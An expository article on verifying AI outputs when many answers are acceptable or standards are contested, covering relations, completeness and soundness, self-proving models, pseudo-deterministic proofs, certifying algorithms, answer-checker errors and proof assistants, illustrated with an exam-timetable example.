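# Verifying AI outputs when many answers are acceptable and correctness is contested

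## Acceptable answers, checkers and disputed standards

Verification means deciding whether an output is correct, for example whether a proof establishes its theorem or a program meets its specification. This is easiest when each question has one right answer and everybody agrees what it is. A multiplication has one product, which anyone can check with a calculator. Much of the work that people now give to AI systems doesn't meet both conditions. Many different itineraries might make a good week in Portugal, and people may disagree about whether a summary of a political dispute is fair.

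The traveller's requirements for the itinerary are fixed, so a checker only has to accept every itinerary that meets them. But people disagree about the requirements for the summary, so even a flawless checker would satisfy only those who share its designer's standard.

### Functions and relations

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. Multiplication is a function, and so is looking up the capital of France. A relation is a set R of pairs (x, y), where y is an output that counts as correct for the input x. The set of acceptable outputs for x, written R(x), may contain many outputs, one, or none. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives familiar examples: a theorem can have many valid proofs, many programs can meet one specification, and a chess position can have several winning moves.

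Suppose a school must schedule four exams in three time slots. Some students sit both exam 1 and exam 2, others sit 2 and 3, and others sit 3 and 4, so none of those pairs may share a slot. Without that restriction, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible timetables. To count the valid ones, we can place the exams in order. Exam 1 can go in any of the three slots, and each later exam must avoid only the slot of the exam before it, which leaves two choices. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 valid timetables. If we write a timetable as a row of slot numbers, 1212 and 1231 are both valid, while 1123 fails because exams 1 and 2 share a slot.

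The size of R(x) depends on the input. If the school has only two slots, two timetables are acceptable, 1212 and 2121. With one slot, none are, so the correct reply is that no acceptable timetable exists.

### Finding and checking

Checking a proposed timetable takes three comparisons, one for each pair of exams with students in common. Finding a timetable is a search problem, which Goldreich (2005) describes in *On Teaching the Basics of Complexity Theory* as the task of finding, given x, a y such that (x, y) is in R, or stating that no such y exists. For four exams, finding a timetable is nearly as easy as checking one. For a university with hundreds of exams and many overlapping enrolments, finding one can be very hard, but checking it still takes one comparison per conflicting pair.

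The P versus NP question asks whether every search problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Goldreich (2010) notes in *The P versus NP Question* that the common belief is that the answer is no, though nobody has proved it. A gap between checking and solving makes it plausible for a weak party to supervise a strong one. If checking a solution were always as much work as finding one, the supervisor might as well do the work. But checking is not always easier, since one can contrive problems in which it is quick to find a solution but hard to recognise an arbitrary one.

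It can be hard to verify that no acceptable answer exists. Anyone can check a proposed timetable by running the three comparisons, but the reply "no timetable exists" comes with nothing to inspect. Sometimes a short argument proves it. If every two of the four exams had students in common, for example, they would need four slots, and the school has three. But nobody knows a method that always produces a short argument for large timetables.

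### What a verifier guarantees

Computer scientists describe verification in terms of a prover and a verifier. The prover is capable but untrusted, and it offers an output and argues for it. The verifier is less capable but trusted, and it accepts or rejects the output. When the verifier just runs a program on the input and output, with no argument from the prover, that program is called a checker.

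A useful verifier offers two guarantees. Completeness means that it accepts a correct output for which the prover argues honestly. Soundness means that it very probably rejects an incorrect output, whatever the prover does. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state both first for functions and then more generally, so as to cover relations. Write ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) for the verdict of verifier V after it has questioned prover P about output y for input x. For a relation R the guarantees then read:

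- Completeness: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every (x, y) in R, Pr[⟨V, P*⟩(x, y) accepts] = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover P and every (x, y) outside R, Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error, and smaller is better. It is a probability because verifiers often test at random to save effort. Suppose a verifier picks one of the three conflicting pairs at random and compares only that pair. It accepts a timetable with a single clash two times in three, so s = 2/3. After twenty independent picks, the chance of missing the clash is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003.

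Either guarantee is trivial without the other. A verifier that accepts everything is perfectly complete, and one that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, which correspond to the two guarantees. For a checker C that returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject, a false rejection is C(x, y) = 0 when the output y is in R(x), and a false acceptance is C(x, y) = 1 when y is outside R(x).

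Both mistakes are easy to make with the exam timetable. Suppose the school's checker compares each proposal with one stored model answer, 1212. It never accepts a bad timetable, but it wrongly rejects 23 of the 24 good ones. Answer keys usually fail this way when applied to a relation, which is why the completeness condition covers "every (x, y) in R" rather than one acceptable output per input. Suppose the programmer then replaces the key with the comparisons but forgets the pair 3-4. The new checker accepts 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 timetables, made up of the 24 good ones and 12 in which exams 3 and 4 collide.

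### Four situations that look alike

So far we have assumed that R is given. In practice, a supervisor often has only outputs and conflicting human verdicts. These conflicts can arise in at least four ways.

A task can have many acceptable outputs even when everyone agrees on the standard, as in the timetable case. If a host asks for a vegetarian dish and one guest brings lentil soup while another brings a mushroom pie, both have met the request. Variety among the answers is then no evidence of a problem. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) accordingly warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a study of how teams label data for AI, that agreement between annotators is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to produce something, such as a video caption.

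People can also disagree because a standard is vague, even if they want the same thing from it. If a landlord's notice asks for quiet "at the weekend", two tenants may differ over whether that includes Friday night, and the landlord could settle the question by clarifying the notice. Instructions for data labelling often have such gaps. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example "Berlin decided ...", where one annotator may label Berlin as a place and another as an organisation until the instructions cover cities that stand for governments. The input can also lack necessary information. Whether a text containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and clearer instructions can't provide that information if it is missing.

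Raters also make mistakes. A tired teacher adds up the marks on a script and writes 67 when the total is 76. After a recount, the teacher will agree that 67 was wrong. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Raters this inconsistent will often disagree with colleagues who hold the same standard.

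Finally, people may hold different standards. Suppose a mother leaves her house to her two children to divide "fairly". The daughter thinks this means half each, while the son, who nursed their mother for six years, thinks he should get more. They can agree on every fact and neither has made a mistake, so rechecking would not settle the dispute. The mother might have settled the question by writing down percentages, but that would have imposed one view of fairness without showing the other to be an error.

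The exam timetable can also become a case of this kind. Suppose the exams office uses the relation R1 described above, with its 24 valid timetables, and the students' union uses a stricter relation, R2, under which nobody should sit exams in two consecutive slots. Any two exams with students in common must then go in slots 1 and 3, so only 1313 and 3131 are valid under R2. The office and the union would disagree about the other 22 timetables even if both counted correctly.

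Real disagreements are harder to sort into these categories than invented examples. Xu and Jurgens mention a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The two groups may have applied different standards, or the community members may have understood the slang better, in which case the academics were mistaken, but we can't tell which from the labels alone.

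One common approach is to tighten the instructions and see what disagreement remains. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after a pilot of about 50 samples, then had five people label each item independently. The five labels all differed from one another in only about 1% of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, since they would have scattered the labels more widely. The result is decent evidence that raters weren't answering at random, but weaker evidence that the guidelines were clear, because a rule with two natural readings would split five people into two groups and would hardly ever produce five different answers.

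This sorting is useful because the remedies differ. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of annotation problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator) and argue that problems that look the same in the finished labels often need different remedies. They also warn against treating agreement as proof of quality, since annotators can all misread the concept in the same way. For example, every tenant might wrongly assume that Friday is exempt.

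*Judgment Sieve* (2023) turns the distinction into a procedure by scoring each item separately for ambiguity and disagreement. High ambiguity triggers a search for more context. If disagreement is high, a new group of people labels the item again, deliberates, and proposes a guideline to resolve their differences. Proposing a guideline is sensible for the landlord's notice. It is optimistic for the inheritance, because the siblings might well agree on a rule, but they would be compromising without either having discovered a mistake.

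### Gallie on disputes that no argument settles

The philosopher W. B. Gallie made the classic argument that people can disagree about a standard without being confused, misinformed or badly instructed, so the fourth situation does not always reduce to one of the others. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two disputes about a picture. People who dispute whether it is painted in oils or in tempera agree on what the words mean, and can settle the question by examining the paint. But people may agree about everything on the canvas and still dispute whether it is a work of art. Gallie held that some disputes of this second kind are genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence on both sides, though no argument can resolve them.

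He argued that people use certain words to praise an achievement with several parts, and they rank the parts differently. One person might take democracy to mean above all the power to vote a government out, another equal access to office for every citizen, and another constant participation in public life. Gallie saw just two main readings of social justice. One is based on merit, like the son's argument in the inheritance quarrel, and the other on co-operation and a decent life for everyone who takes part.

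An obvious objection is that such people are using one word for two things and should use two words. Gallie added two conditions in response. The rivals must all trace their use of the word to a common model whose authority they accept, as many political movements do with the French Revolution, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to sustain that original achievement. Where those conditions fail, the concept may just be confused, and the right response is to clear up the confusion. Gallie admitted that none of his own examples fits perfectly. His label therefore does not suit every long-running dispute, and a contested standard in the sense of R1 and R2 can exist without meeting all of his conditions.

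He also did not think that every view is acceptable. An argument can have force even for people it fails to convert, and it can give someone who is wavering a good reason to change sides. Rival standards may also overlap a good deal. For example, a timetable that puts exams 1 and 2 in the same slot is unacceptable to both the office and the union.

Writers on AI have begun to use the idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies it to the word "intelligence" and argues that when AI companies use definitions with different commercial and regulatory consequences, nobody can treat the differences as random variation around one underlying quantity. The paper leaves open whether "intelligence" meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the one requiring a shared model.

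### When the verdict becomes the target

Overseers of AI face these problems whenever they grade a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined either used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure or did not define it at all. Even if a score on such a benchmark is repeatable, people may still disagree about what the model is good at.

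A grader's errors matter more in training, because its verdicts shape the model. Amit and colleagues describe a simple training method, which they call reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model receives an input, produces an output and answers the verifier's questions. If the verifier accepts, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make that whole exchange more likely. If the verifier rejects, the algorithm changes nothing. On average, these adjustments raise the probability of acceptance. The true relation R affects training only through the verifier, so a sound verifier steers the model towards correct outputs, but a faulty one can reinforce incorrect outputs that it accepts.

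If the school used the single stored timetable as its checker, it would train a model to produce 1212 and would never reward the other 23 good answers. The checker that omits the pair 3-4 would reward the 12 timetables with a clash as much as the valid ones. A programmer can repair both checkers because everyone agrees which timetables they should accept.

Developers now apply the same kind of training to open-ended work such as medical advice and long reports, where the grader is often another language model that scores answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. When such a grader needs fixing, people may not agree on what it should reward. If the exams office trains a model against a checker that matches R1 perfectly, the model can get full marks for any of the 22 timetables that the students' union would refuse, and debugging the checker won't settle whether the office should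 treat that as a problem.

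## Interactive proofs when an input has many correct outputs

A model's accuracy on a test set is an average, so a student using a model that answers 99% of algebra questions correctly still can't tell whether it is right about their question. Amit and colleagues propose training the model to convince a verifier of each answer separately, and call the result a self-proving model. The model acts as the prover, giving an output y for an input x and answering the verifier's queries about y. The verifier is a program that people have written and analysed by hand, so users don't need to trust the model.

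Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. Its proof is a pair of integers, 1 and −1, that combine the inputs into the answer: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The same reasoning applies to other inputs, so this verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

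### From one right answer to many

The basic definition covers tasks with exactly one correct output, F*(x), for each input x. For a verifier V, completeness applies only to F*(x), and soundness, with error s, applies to every other output. Both guarantees hold for every input. A trained model cannot be expected to be perfect on every input, so the requirement on the model is an average over inputs. The verifiability of a model P is the probability that V accepts when x is drawn from a distribution μ and P supplies both the output and the replies to V. The model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. On unfamiliar inputs the model may often fail to prove its answers, but V will still reject wrong answers, except with probability at most s, because soundness does not depend on μ.

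Amit and colleagues then generalise the definition to relations. They introduce a threshold λ and a loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how bad y is as an output for x. The acceptable outputs are those with loss 0. Completeness now applies to all acceptable outputs, and soundness applies to every output with a loss above λ.

Neither guarantee covers an output whose loss is above 0 but no higher than λ. The paper's example of a graded loss is counting the primes up to a given number, where the loss grows with the distance from the true count. There are 25 primes up to 100. If the tolerance is 2, V must accept an honestly argued 25 and must reject 22 or 28 with high probability, but it may accept or reject 23, 24, 26 or 27. For the exam timetable, the loss could be the share of the three conflicting pairs that clash. With λ = 1/3, V could then approve a timetable with one clash without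 violating either guarantee. A school that wants no clashes can set λ = 0, so that V must reject any timetable containing a clash with high probability.

We can now work out what a high acceptance rate implies. An output that V accepts is either within the threshold or beyond it, so

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and ℓ ≤ λ] + Pr[V accepts and ℓ > λ] ≤ Pr[ℓ ≤ λ] + s.

So Pr[ℓ ≤ λ] ≥ β − s. If V accepts the model's outputs with probability 0.95 and has a soundness error of 0.01, at least 94% of the outputs are within the threshold.

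That figure covers all outputs, including those V rejects. A user who sees V accept an output can usually be more confident. At most 6% of outputs are beyond the threshold and V accepts at most 1% of those, so at most 0.06% of all outputs are both bad and accepted. Since V accepts 95% of outputs, that is fewer than 1 in 1,500 of the accepted ones. Acceptance is much less reassuring when the model is poor. If V accepts only 2% of a model's outputs, about half of those acceptances could be mistakes.

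When an input has no acceptable output, soundness requires V to reject every proposal. So if a tenth of the requests are impossible, even a perfect model can't get much above 90% acceptance. To credit the model for replying "no timetable exists", the designer has to count that reply as an output and provide a way to prove it.

The relational version is so far only a definition. The bound follows from it directly, but Amit and colleagues prove their theorems about training for the case with one correct answer.

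### Outputs that are nearly acceptable

The gap between completeness and soundness comes from an earlier paper, *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013). Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson wanted a verifier that could check a delegated computation while reading only a small part of the data. Such a verifier can easily miss a single wrong entry, so in their definition it must accept everything correct but only has to reject what is far from correct.

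Amit and colleagues show that their definition gives a proof of this kind if the loss is the fraction of tokens in y that would have to change to make it acceptable. The timetable 1123 becomes valid if we change its first digit to 2, so its loss is 1/4. The timetable 1111 needs two changes, so its loss is 1/2. With λ = 1/4, V must reject 1111 with high probability but may accept 1123. This loss suits some tasks badly. A prescription for 100 mg, ten times the correct dose of 10 mg, may have only one wrong token.

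Proofs of proximity are a better fit when the claim is an average. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who wants to check a developer's claim about a model, such as "97% of its replies are harmless". Let g be the gap between the error the auditor will tolerate and the error the auditor must catch. In the simplest protocol, the developer labels about 1/g² sampled replies. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim, then relabels about 1/g replies chosen at random from the sample. If the claim is off by g, roughly a fraction g of the labels must be false, so a few times 1/g random checks will probably find a false label. For g = 0.01, that means around 10,000 labels for the developer and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. An auditor who can't control how the inputs are generated must still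 collect the whole sample.

Couteau and colleagues also allow the two parties to label honestly but differently. If their labels differ by κ on average, the protocol works only when g is more than 2κ. Raters who flatly disagree about 3% of replies can therefore check a claim only to within a little over 6 percentage points. This margin is tolerable when the parties disagree only on a few ambiguous cases, but the protocol offers little when they hold different standards. The exams office and the students' union, for example, disagree about 22 of the 24 timetables that the office accepts.

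### Two ways to train a self-proving model

Transcript Learning is a form of imitation. The learner starts with a stock of transcripts, each containing an input, a correct output and a full exchange that led the verifier to accept. For each transcript, the training algorithm computes the probability that the model would have produced the same output and the same replies to the same queries, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise it. The quantity it maximises is the agreement:

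A(θ) = Pr[the model's output and replies match those in the transcript].

The verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces a transcript, so verifiability is always at least as high as agreement. The model's probability of writing a whole transcript is the product of its probabilities α₁, α₂, ... for the individual tokens. The update is this product times the sum of the gradients of log α₁, log α₂ and so on, so a transcript that the model would almost never write hardly changes the parameters.

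If an efficient honest prover exists, the learner can run it to produce the transcripts. Otherwise it may be possible to work backwards, for example by choosing a timetable first and then inventing student enrolments that fit it. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn the generator's patterns instead of learning to solve problems.

Transcript Learning provably yields an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts. C limits the number of tokens in the proof, B limits the size of the model's parameters, and L limits how sharply its log-probabilities respond to changes in those parameters. Halving ε takes four times as many transcripts. The theorem assumes that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general, and that some setting of the parameters reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.

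Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no transcripts, because it reinforces the model's own accepted exchanges. On average, each update follows the gradient of verifiability. But the model gets only one bit of feedback per exchange, and if the verifier never accepts, the model learns nothing. The natural approach is to start with Transcript Learning and switch to reinforcement once the model can prove some of its answers. Amit and colleagues leave open when the reinforcement method converges.

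Developers have still used the method widely. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the method's inventors, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of it. Tülu 3's developers used this kind of reinforcement learning to train the language model. Paradise says the verifiers in such work "have rarely been provably sound". Without a proof of soundness, nobody knows s, so the bound β − s gives no assurance. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) moves further from hand-written verifiers by training the verifier as well as the prover.

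### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor, using the verifier that checks a pair of multipliers. They trained a small transformer (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 pairs not used in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
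| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the training transcripts also contained the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding both the divisor and the multipliers. Adding these steps helped most, and each run took about 75 minutes, compared with a month and four days for the reinforcement run on the same machine. The size of the gain from reinforcement is unclear because the paper gives that run's starting point as 40% in one place and 48% in another. The models trained on worked steps also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the transcripts had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

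After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the model's answers, but only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct ones that the model failed to prove. The verifier is still complete, because completeness only means that an honest prover could have proved those answers correct. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless the model is good at proving its correct answers.

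### Why imitation has a ceiling

Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so the experiment can't show how well training works when an input has many correct outputs. The same divisor can have more than one proof, though. For 212 and 159, the multipliers −2 and 3 also work, since −2 × 212 + 3 × 159 = 53. The model still had a single target for each input, because Euclid's algorithm always produces the same pair of multipliers.

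The definition of agreement is enough to work out what happens without a single target. Suppose an input has k acceptable outputs and the transcripts draw evenly from them. Whatever acceptable output the model gives, the transcript contains the same one with probability 1/k. So

Pr[the outputs match] = (1/k) × Pr[the model's output is acceptable] ≤ 1/k.

The replies must also match, which can only lower the agreement. For the exam timetable, agreement can be at most 1/24, or about 4%. A model that always answers 1212 reaches this maximum, as does one that spreads its answers evenly over all 24 valid timetables, and the verifier would accept both every time.

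This makes the convergence theorem useless for such tasks. It assumes that agreement is at least 1 − ε/2, but when each input has two outputs drawn with equal probability, agreement can't exceed 1/2. Then ε must be at least 1, and the theorem guarantees only that verifiability is at least zero.

Transcript Learning might still work in practice. In the equation above, the chance of a match rises with the share of acceptable outputs, so training pushes the model in the right direction. But it distorts the goal by giving an input with two acceptable outputs twelve times as much weight as one with 24. Also, if the transcripts favour one output, say because half of them contain 1212, the model maximises agreement by always giving that output.

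Reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts avoids both distortions, because every acceptable output gets the same reward. Its gradient formula depends only on whether the verifier accepts, so the formula appears to apply to relations unchanged. But this training does not reward the model for producing more than one of the acceptable outputs.

### Fixing one answer in advance

The ceiling disappears if everyone agrees beforehand which acceptable output to use. The school could always ask for the valid timetable that comes first in numerical order, which is 1212. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, studied randomised algorithms that, for each input x, very probably return the same acceptable output, s(x), on every run. Computer scientists now call these algorithms pseudo-deterministic. They are useful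 when several computers must produce the same cryptographic key, or for checking a computation by running it twice and comparing the results.

Gat and Goldwasser proved that a relation has such an algorithm exactly when a deterministic procedure can build an answer by asking yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm can settle efficiently. For the timetable, one could ask whether a valid timetable exists with exam 1 in slot 1, fix that slot if the answer is yes, and go on to exam 2. These questions are easy to answer for four exams, but nobody knows how to answer them efficiently for large timetables in general.

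Requiring the same answer every time can make an easy search much harder. *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) discusses a problem in which the input is a string of N bits, at least half of them 1s, and the task is to name the position of any 1. Checking random positions finds a 1 in at most two tries on average. But an algorithm that must name the same position every time it runs on the same string needs a number of checks that grows at least as fast as √N, even on a quantum computer, which is on the order of a thousand checks for a million bits.

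They also construct a more extreme problem, in which the task is to output any string of m bits except one hidden string. A random guess fails with probability 1 in 2ᵐ, or about one in a thousand for m = 10. But to be sure of avoiding the hidden string with the same answer every time, an algorithm has to learn something about that string, which takes a number of looks proportional to the size of the whole input. For several other search problems, such as finding a triangle in a network, Aaronson and colleagues show that a quantum algorithm can settle on one answer with few extra looks.

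An untrusted prover might offer an acceptable output that isn't the agreed one. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) require that an honest prover can get the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3, and that with any other prover the verifier outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3. This prevents the prover from picking whichever acceptable answer suits it, but the verifier also rejects every other member of R(x), including the 23 other valid timetables.

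They show that this is possible for graph isomorphism, the task of relabelling one network so that it matches another. A triangle can be matched to another triangle in six ways, and larger networks may allow many more. The prover supplies one matching and all the symmetries of the first network. Every other matching combines the given one with a symmetry, so the verifier can work out which matching comes first. To check that the list of symmetries is complete, the verifier needs proofs that certain pairs of networks do not match. It secretly picks one network of the pair, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a capable prover can always answer correctly. If they match, the prover can only guess, and over repeated rounds it will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

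This takes a constant number of rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a constant-round protocol is unlikely to exist for the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. If one existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. For problems that are feasible to solve, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which the prover's work stays feasible and the verifier does much less work than it would need to find the answer alone.

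### Acceptable, impossible and best

To prove that 1212 is the first valid timetable, the prover has to show that it is valid and that every earlier timetable is invalid. A single example can't establish the second claim. The same difficulty arises whenever a model's output includes the claim that a request is impossible or that its answer is the best available.

A solver for logical formulas returns either values that make the formula true or a certificate that no such values exist. The values are quick to check, but the certificate can be enormous. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) notes that the largest certificates at recent solver competitions approach a terabyte, and that in the worst case their size grows exponentially unless the problem classes NP and coNP are the same, though most experts think they differ. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification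 of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a protocol in which a client too weak to download such a certificate questions the prover about it instead.

A small timetable shows how questioning can replace reading. Suppose three exams all have students in common and the school has only two slots, numbered 0 and 1. Write a, b and c for the slots of the three exams, and let P(a, b, c) = (a − b)²(b − c)²(a − c)². This equals 1 for a valid timetable and 0 for any other, so adding it up over the eight possible timetables counts the valid ones. The prover claims that the total is 0. The two parties can then use a method called the sum-check protocol:

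1. The prover adds up P over b and c, leaves a as a variable, and sends the result, g(a) = 2a²(a − 1)².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0. It then picks a random number for a, say 3, and computes g(3) = 72.
3. The prover must now show that P(3, b, c) adds up to 72 over the four choices of b and c. They repeat the first two steps for b and then for c, until a single value of P remains, which the verifier computes for itself.

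A prover that lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in place of g. Two different polynomials of degree 4 agree at no more than four points, so if the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, the prover goes undetected with probability at most 4 in a million per round. Listing all eight timetables would be quicker for three exams, but with 100 exams there are 2¹⁰⁰ timetables and the protocol needs only 100 rounds. The prover may still have to do an enormous calculation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same protocol can prove that a solution is the first in order, if the number of rounds may grow with the size of the problem.

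Proving that an answer is the best possible requires an example that achieves it and a proof that nothing better exists. In the original four-exam problem, the timetable 1212 shows that two slots are enough. One slot is too few because exams 1 and 2 share students, so two is the minimum. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how software does this for harder problems. Once the solver has found a solution, it requires any further solution to be better and derives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A separate program can check each step.

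These methods are well established in some fields and new in others. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual competition for logic solvers has required proofs of impossibility for about a decade. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certifying that a plan, such as a robot's sequence of actions, is optimal as "still in its infancy", and proposes attaching to each plan a proof that no better one exists.

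An AI travel assistant that offers "the cheapest itinerary that meets your requirements" is claiming that no cheaper itinerary meets them. The traveller can check the dates, connections and price, but those checks don't show that the itinerary is the cheapest. Proving that would require a fixed list of flights and fares, and an argument that no cheaper combination from the list meets the requirements.

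## Automatic checkers that accept any valid answer

A program can grade an itinerary by comparing it with a known good itinerary or by checking it against the traveller's requirements, such as the dates, connections and price. Comparison needs only one good answer, but it rejects all the others. The school's checker, for example, compared each timetable with 1212 and rejected 23 of the 24 valid ones. A program that checks the requirements can accept all 24, provided that someone has written down every requirement.

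A checker can easily leave out a requirement. If the school's checker tests only that exams with students in common have different slots, it will accept the timetable 1234, which uses a fourth slot when the school has only three. It will also accept an empty timetable, because nothing in it can clash. The checker also has to test that every exam has a slot and that the slot is 1, 2 or 3.

### Comparing answers in mathematics

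A mathematics question often has one right answer, but that answer can be written in many ways, such as 1/2 or 0.5, so a checker that compares answers needs rules for recognising equal expressions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took about 5,000 correct answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and gave them to four widely used checkers. Any rejection was therefore a false rejection, and nobody needed to judge the cases by hand. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst accepted 53.8%.

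Most of the failures were trivial. With one library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of them, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to get it rejected. Two settings of the same library gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Models add stray full stops less often than Xin did, so these rates don't measure how many marks a model loses. But a benchmark score does depend on the checker's settings, which papers almost never report.

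One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which would suit a measurement but not a count, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors and report that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics questions, these checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The problem may grow, since *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that false rejections became more common as the tested models got stronger.

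*TinyV* (2025) attributes many false rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference answer, and adds a second verifier to correct these rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with such corrections scored 54.5, compared with 51.8 without them. Graders of whole proofs can also be too rigid. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a grader that rejected a valid proof because it built a family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

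### Program checkers and witnesses

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, considered how to check a program's answer when nobody has a reference answer. A program P is supposed to compute a function f, and a user wants to know whether P's answer for one particular input is right. Their checker may run P on any other inputs. It must very probably accept the answer if P is right on every input, and very probably reject it if the answer is wrong.

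If P reports that two networks do not match, the checker can reuse the scrambling test from the interactive proof that two networks differ. The checker uses P as the prover, running P on the scrambled network and the first one to see whether P reports a match.

The checker may reject a program's correct answer if the program is wrong on other inputs, because neither guarantee covers that case. This limits the method's use with language models, which nearly always make mistakes on some inputs.

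In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) expect a program to return more than an answer. A certifying algorithm returns each output with a witness, which is evidence that makes the output easy to check. Suppose a school has five exams and two slots. Each exam shares students with the next, and exam 5 shares students with exam 1. An ordinary program would reply that no timetable exists, but a certifying program would also return the loop 1-2-3-4-5-1. Exams that share students need different slots, so exams around the loop would have to alternate between the two. With five exams, alternating puts exams 1 and 5 in the same slot, even though they share students.

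With two slots, every impossible case contains a loop of conflicts with odd length. The user doesn't need to know that theorem, only why this particular loop rules out a timetable. For three slots, no known kind of evidence is both present in every impossible case and this easy to check.

A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, shows why witnesses are useful. One of its programs checked whether a network could be drawn on flat paper without any lines crossing. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a mistake. The program wrongly reported that some networks could not be drawn this way, and users had no evidence to inspect. The developers fixed the bug and changed the program to also return either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the same design to tools that verify other software.

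A checker for witnesses still needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. McConnell and colleagues express it as a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the input and output must satisfy together. The postcondition is the acceptance relation R. In one of their examples, Mathematica 4.2, a program for mathematical calculations, returned 2 as the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2. A checker that tested both equations would have rejected 2, because no number satisfies both.

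Programming contests use the same approach for problems with several right answers. The organisers write a small program, often called a special judge, that checks each contestant's output against the problem's requirements. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) takes a similar approach to false mathematical claims. For instance, 9, 15 and 21 are all counterexamples to the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, and a checker should accept any of them.

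One of the paper's authors independently judged 177 counterexamples that models proposed and agreed with 99 of the checker's 101 acceptances and 74 of its 76 rejections. Some of the confirmed rejections contained correct mathematics and failed only because the model used the wrong name for part of a software library. These answers are wrong if the task is to write working code, but a mathematician might have accepted them.

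### Proof assistants

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem because it doesn't compare proofs with a reference.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in which Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had asked for. They proved that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. Their proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A can be nonzero. When they asked ChatGPT-6 to write this proof in Lean, it skipped the change of coordinates and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Lean was right to accept the new proof because it also establishes the theorem.

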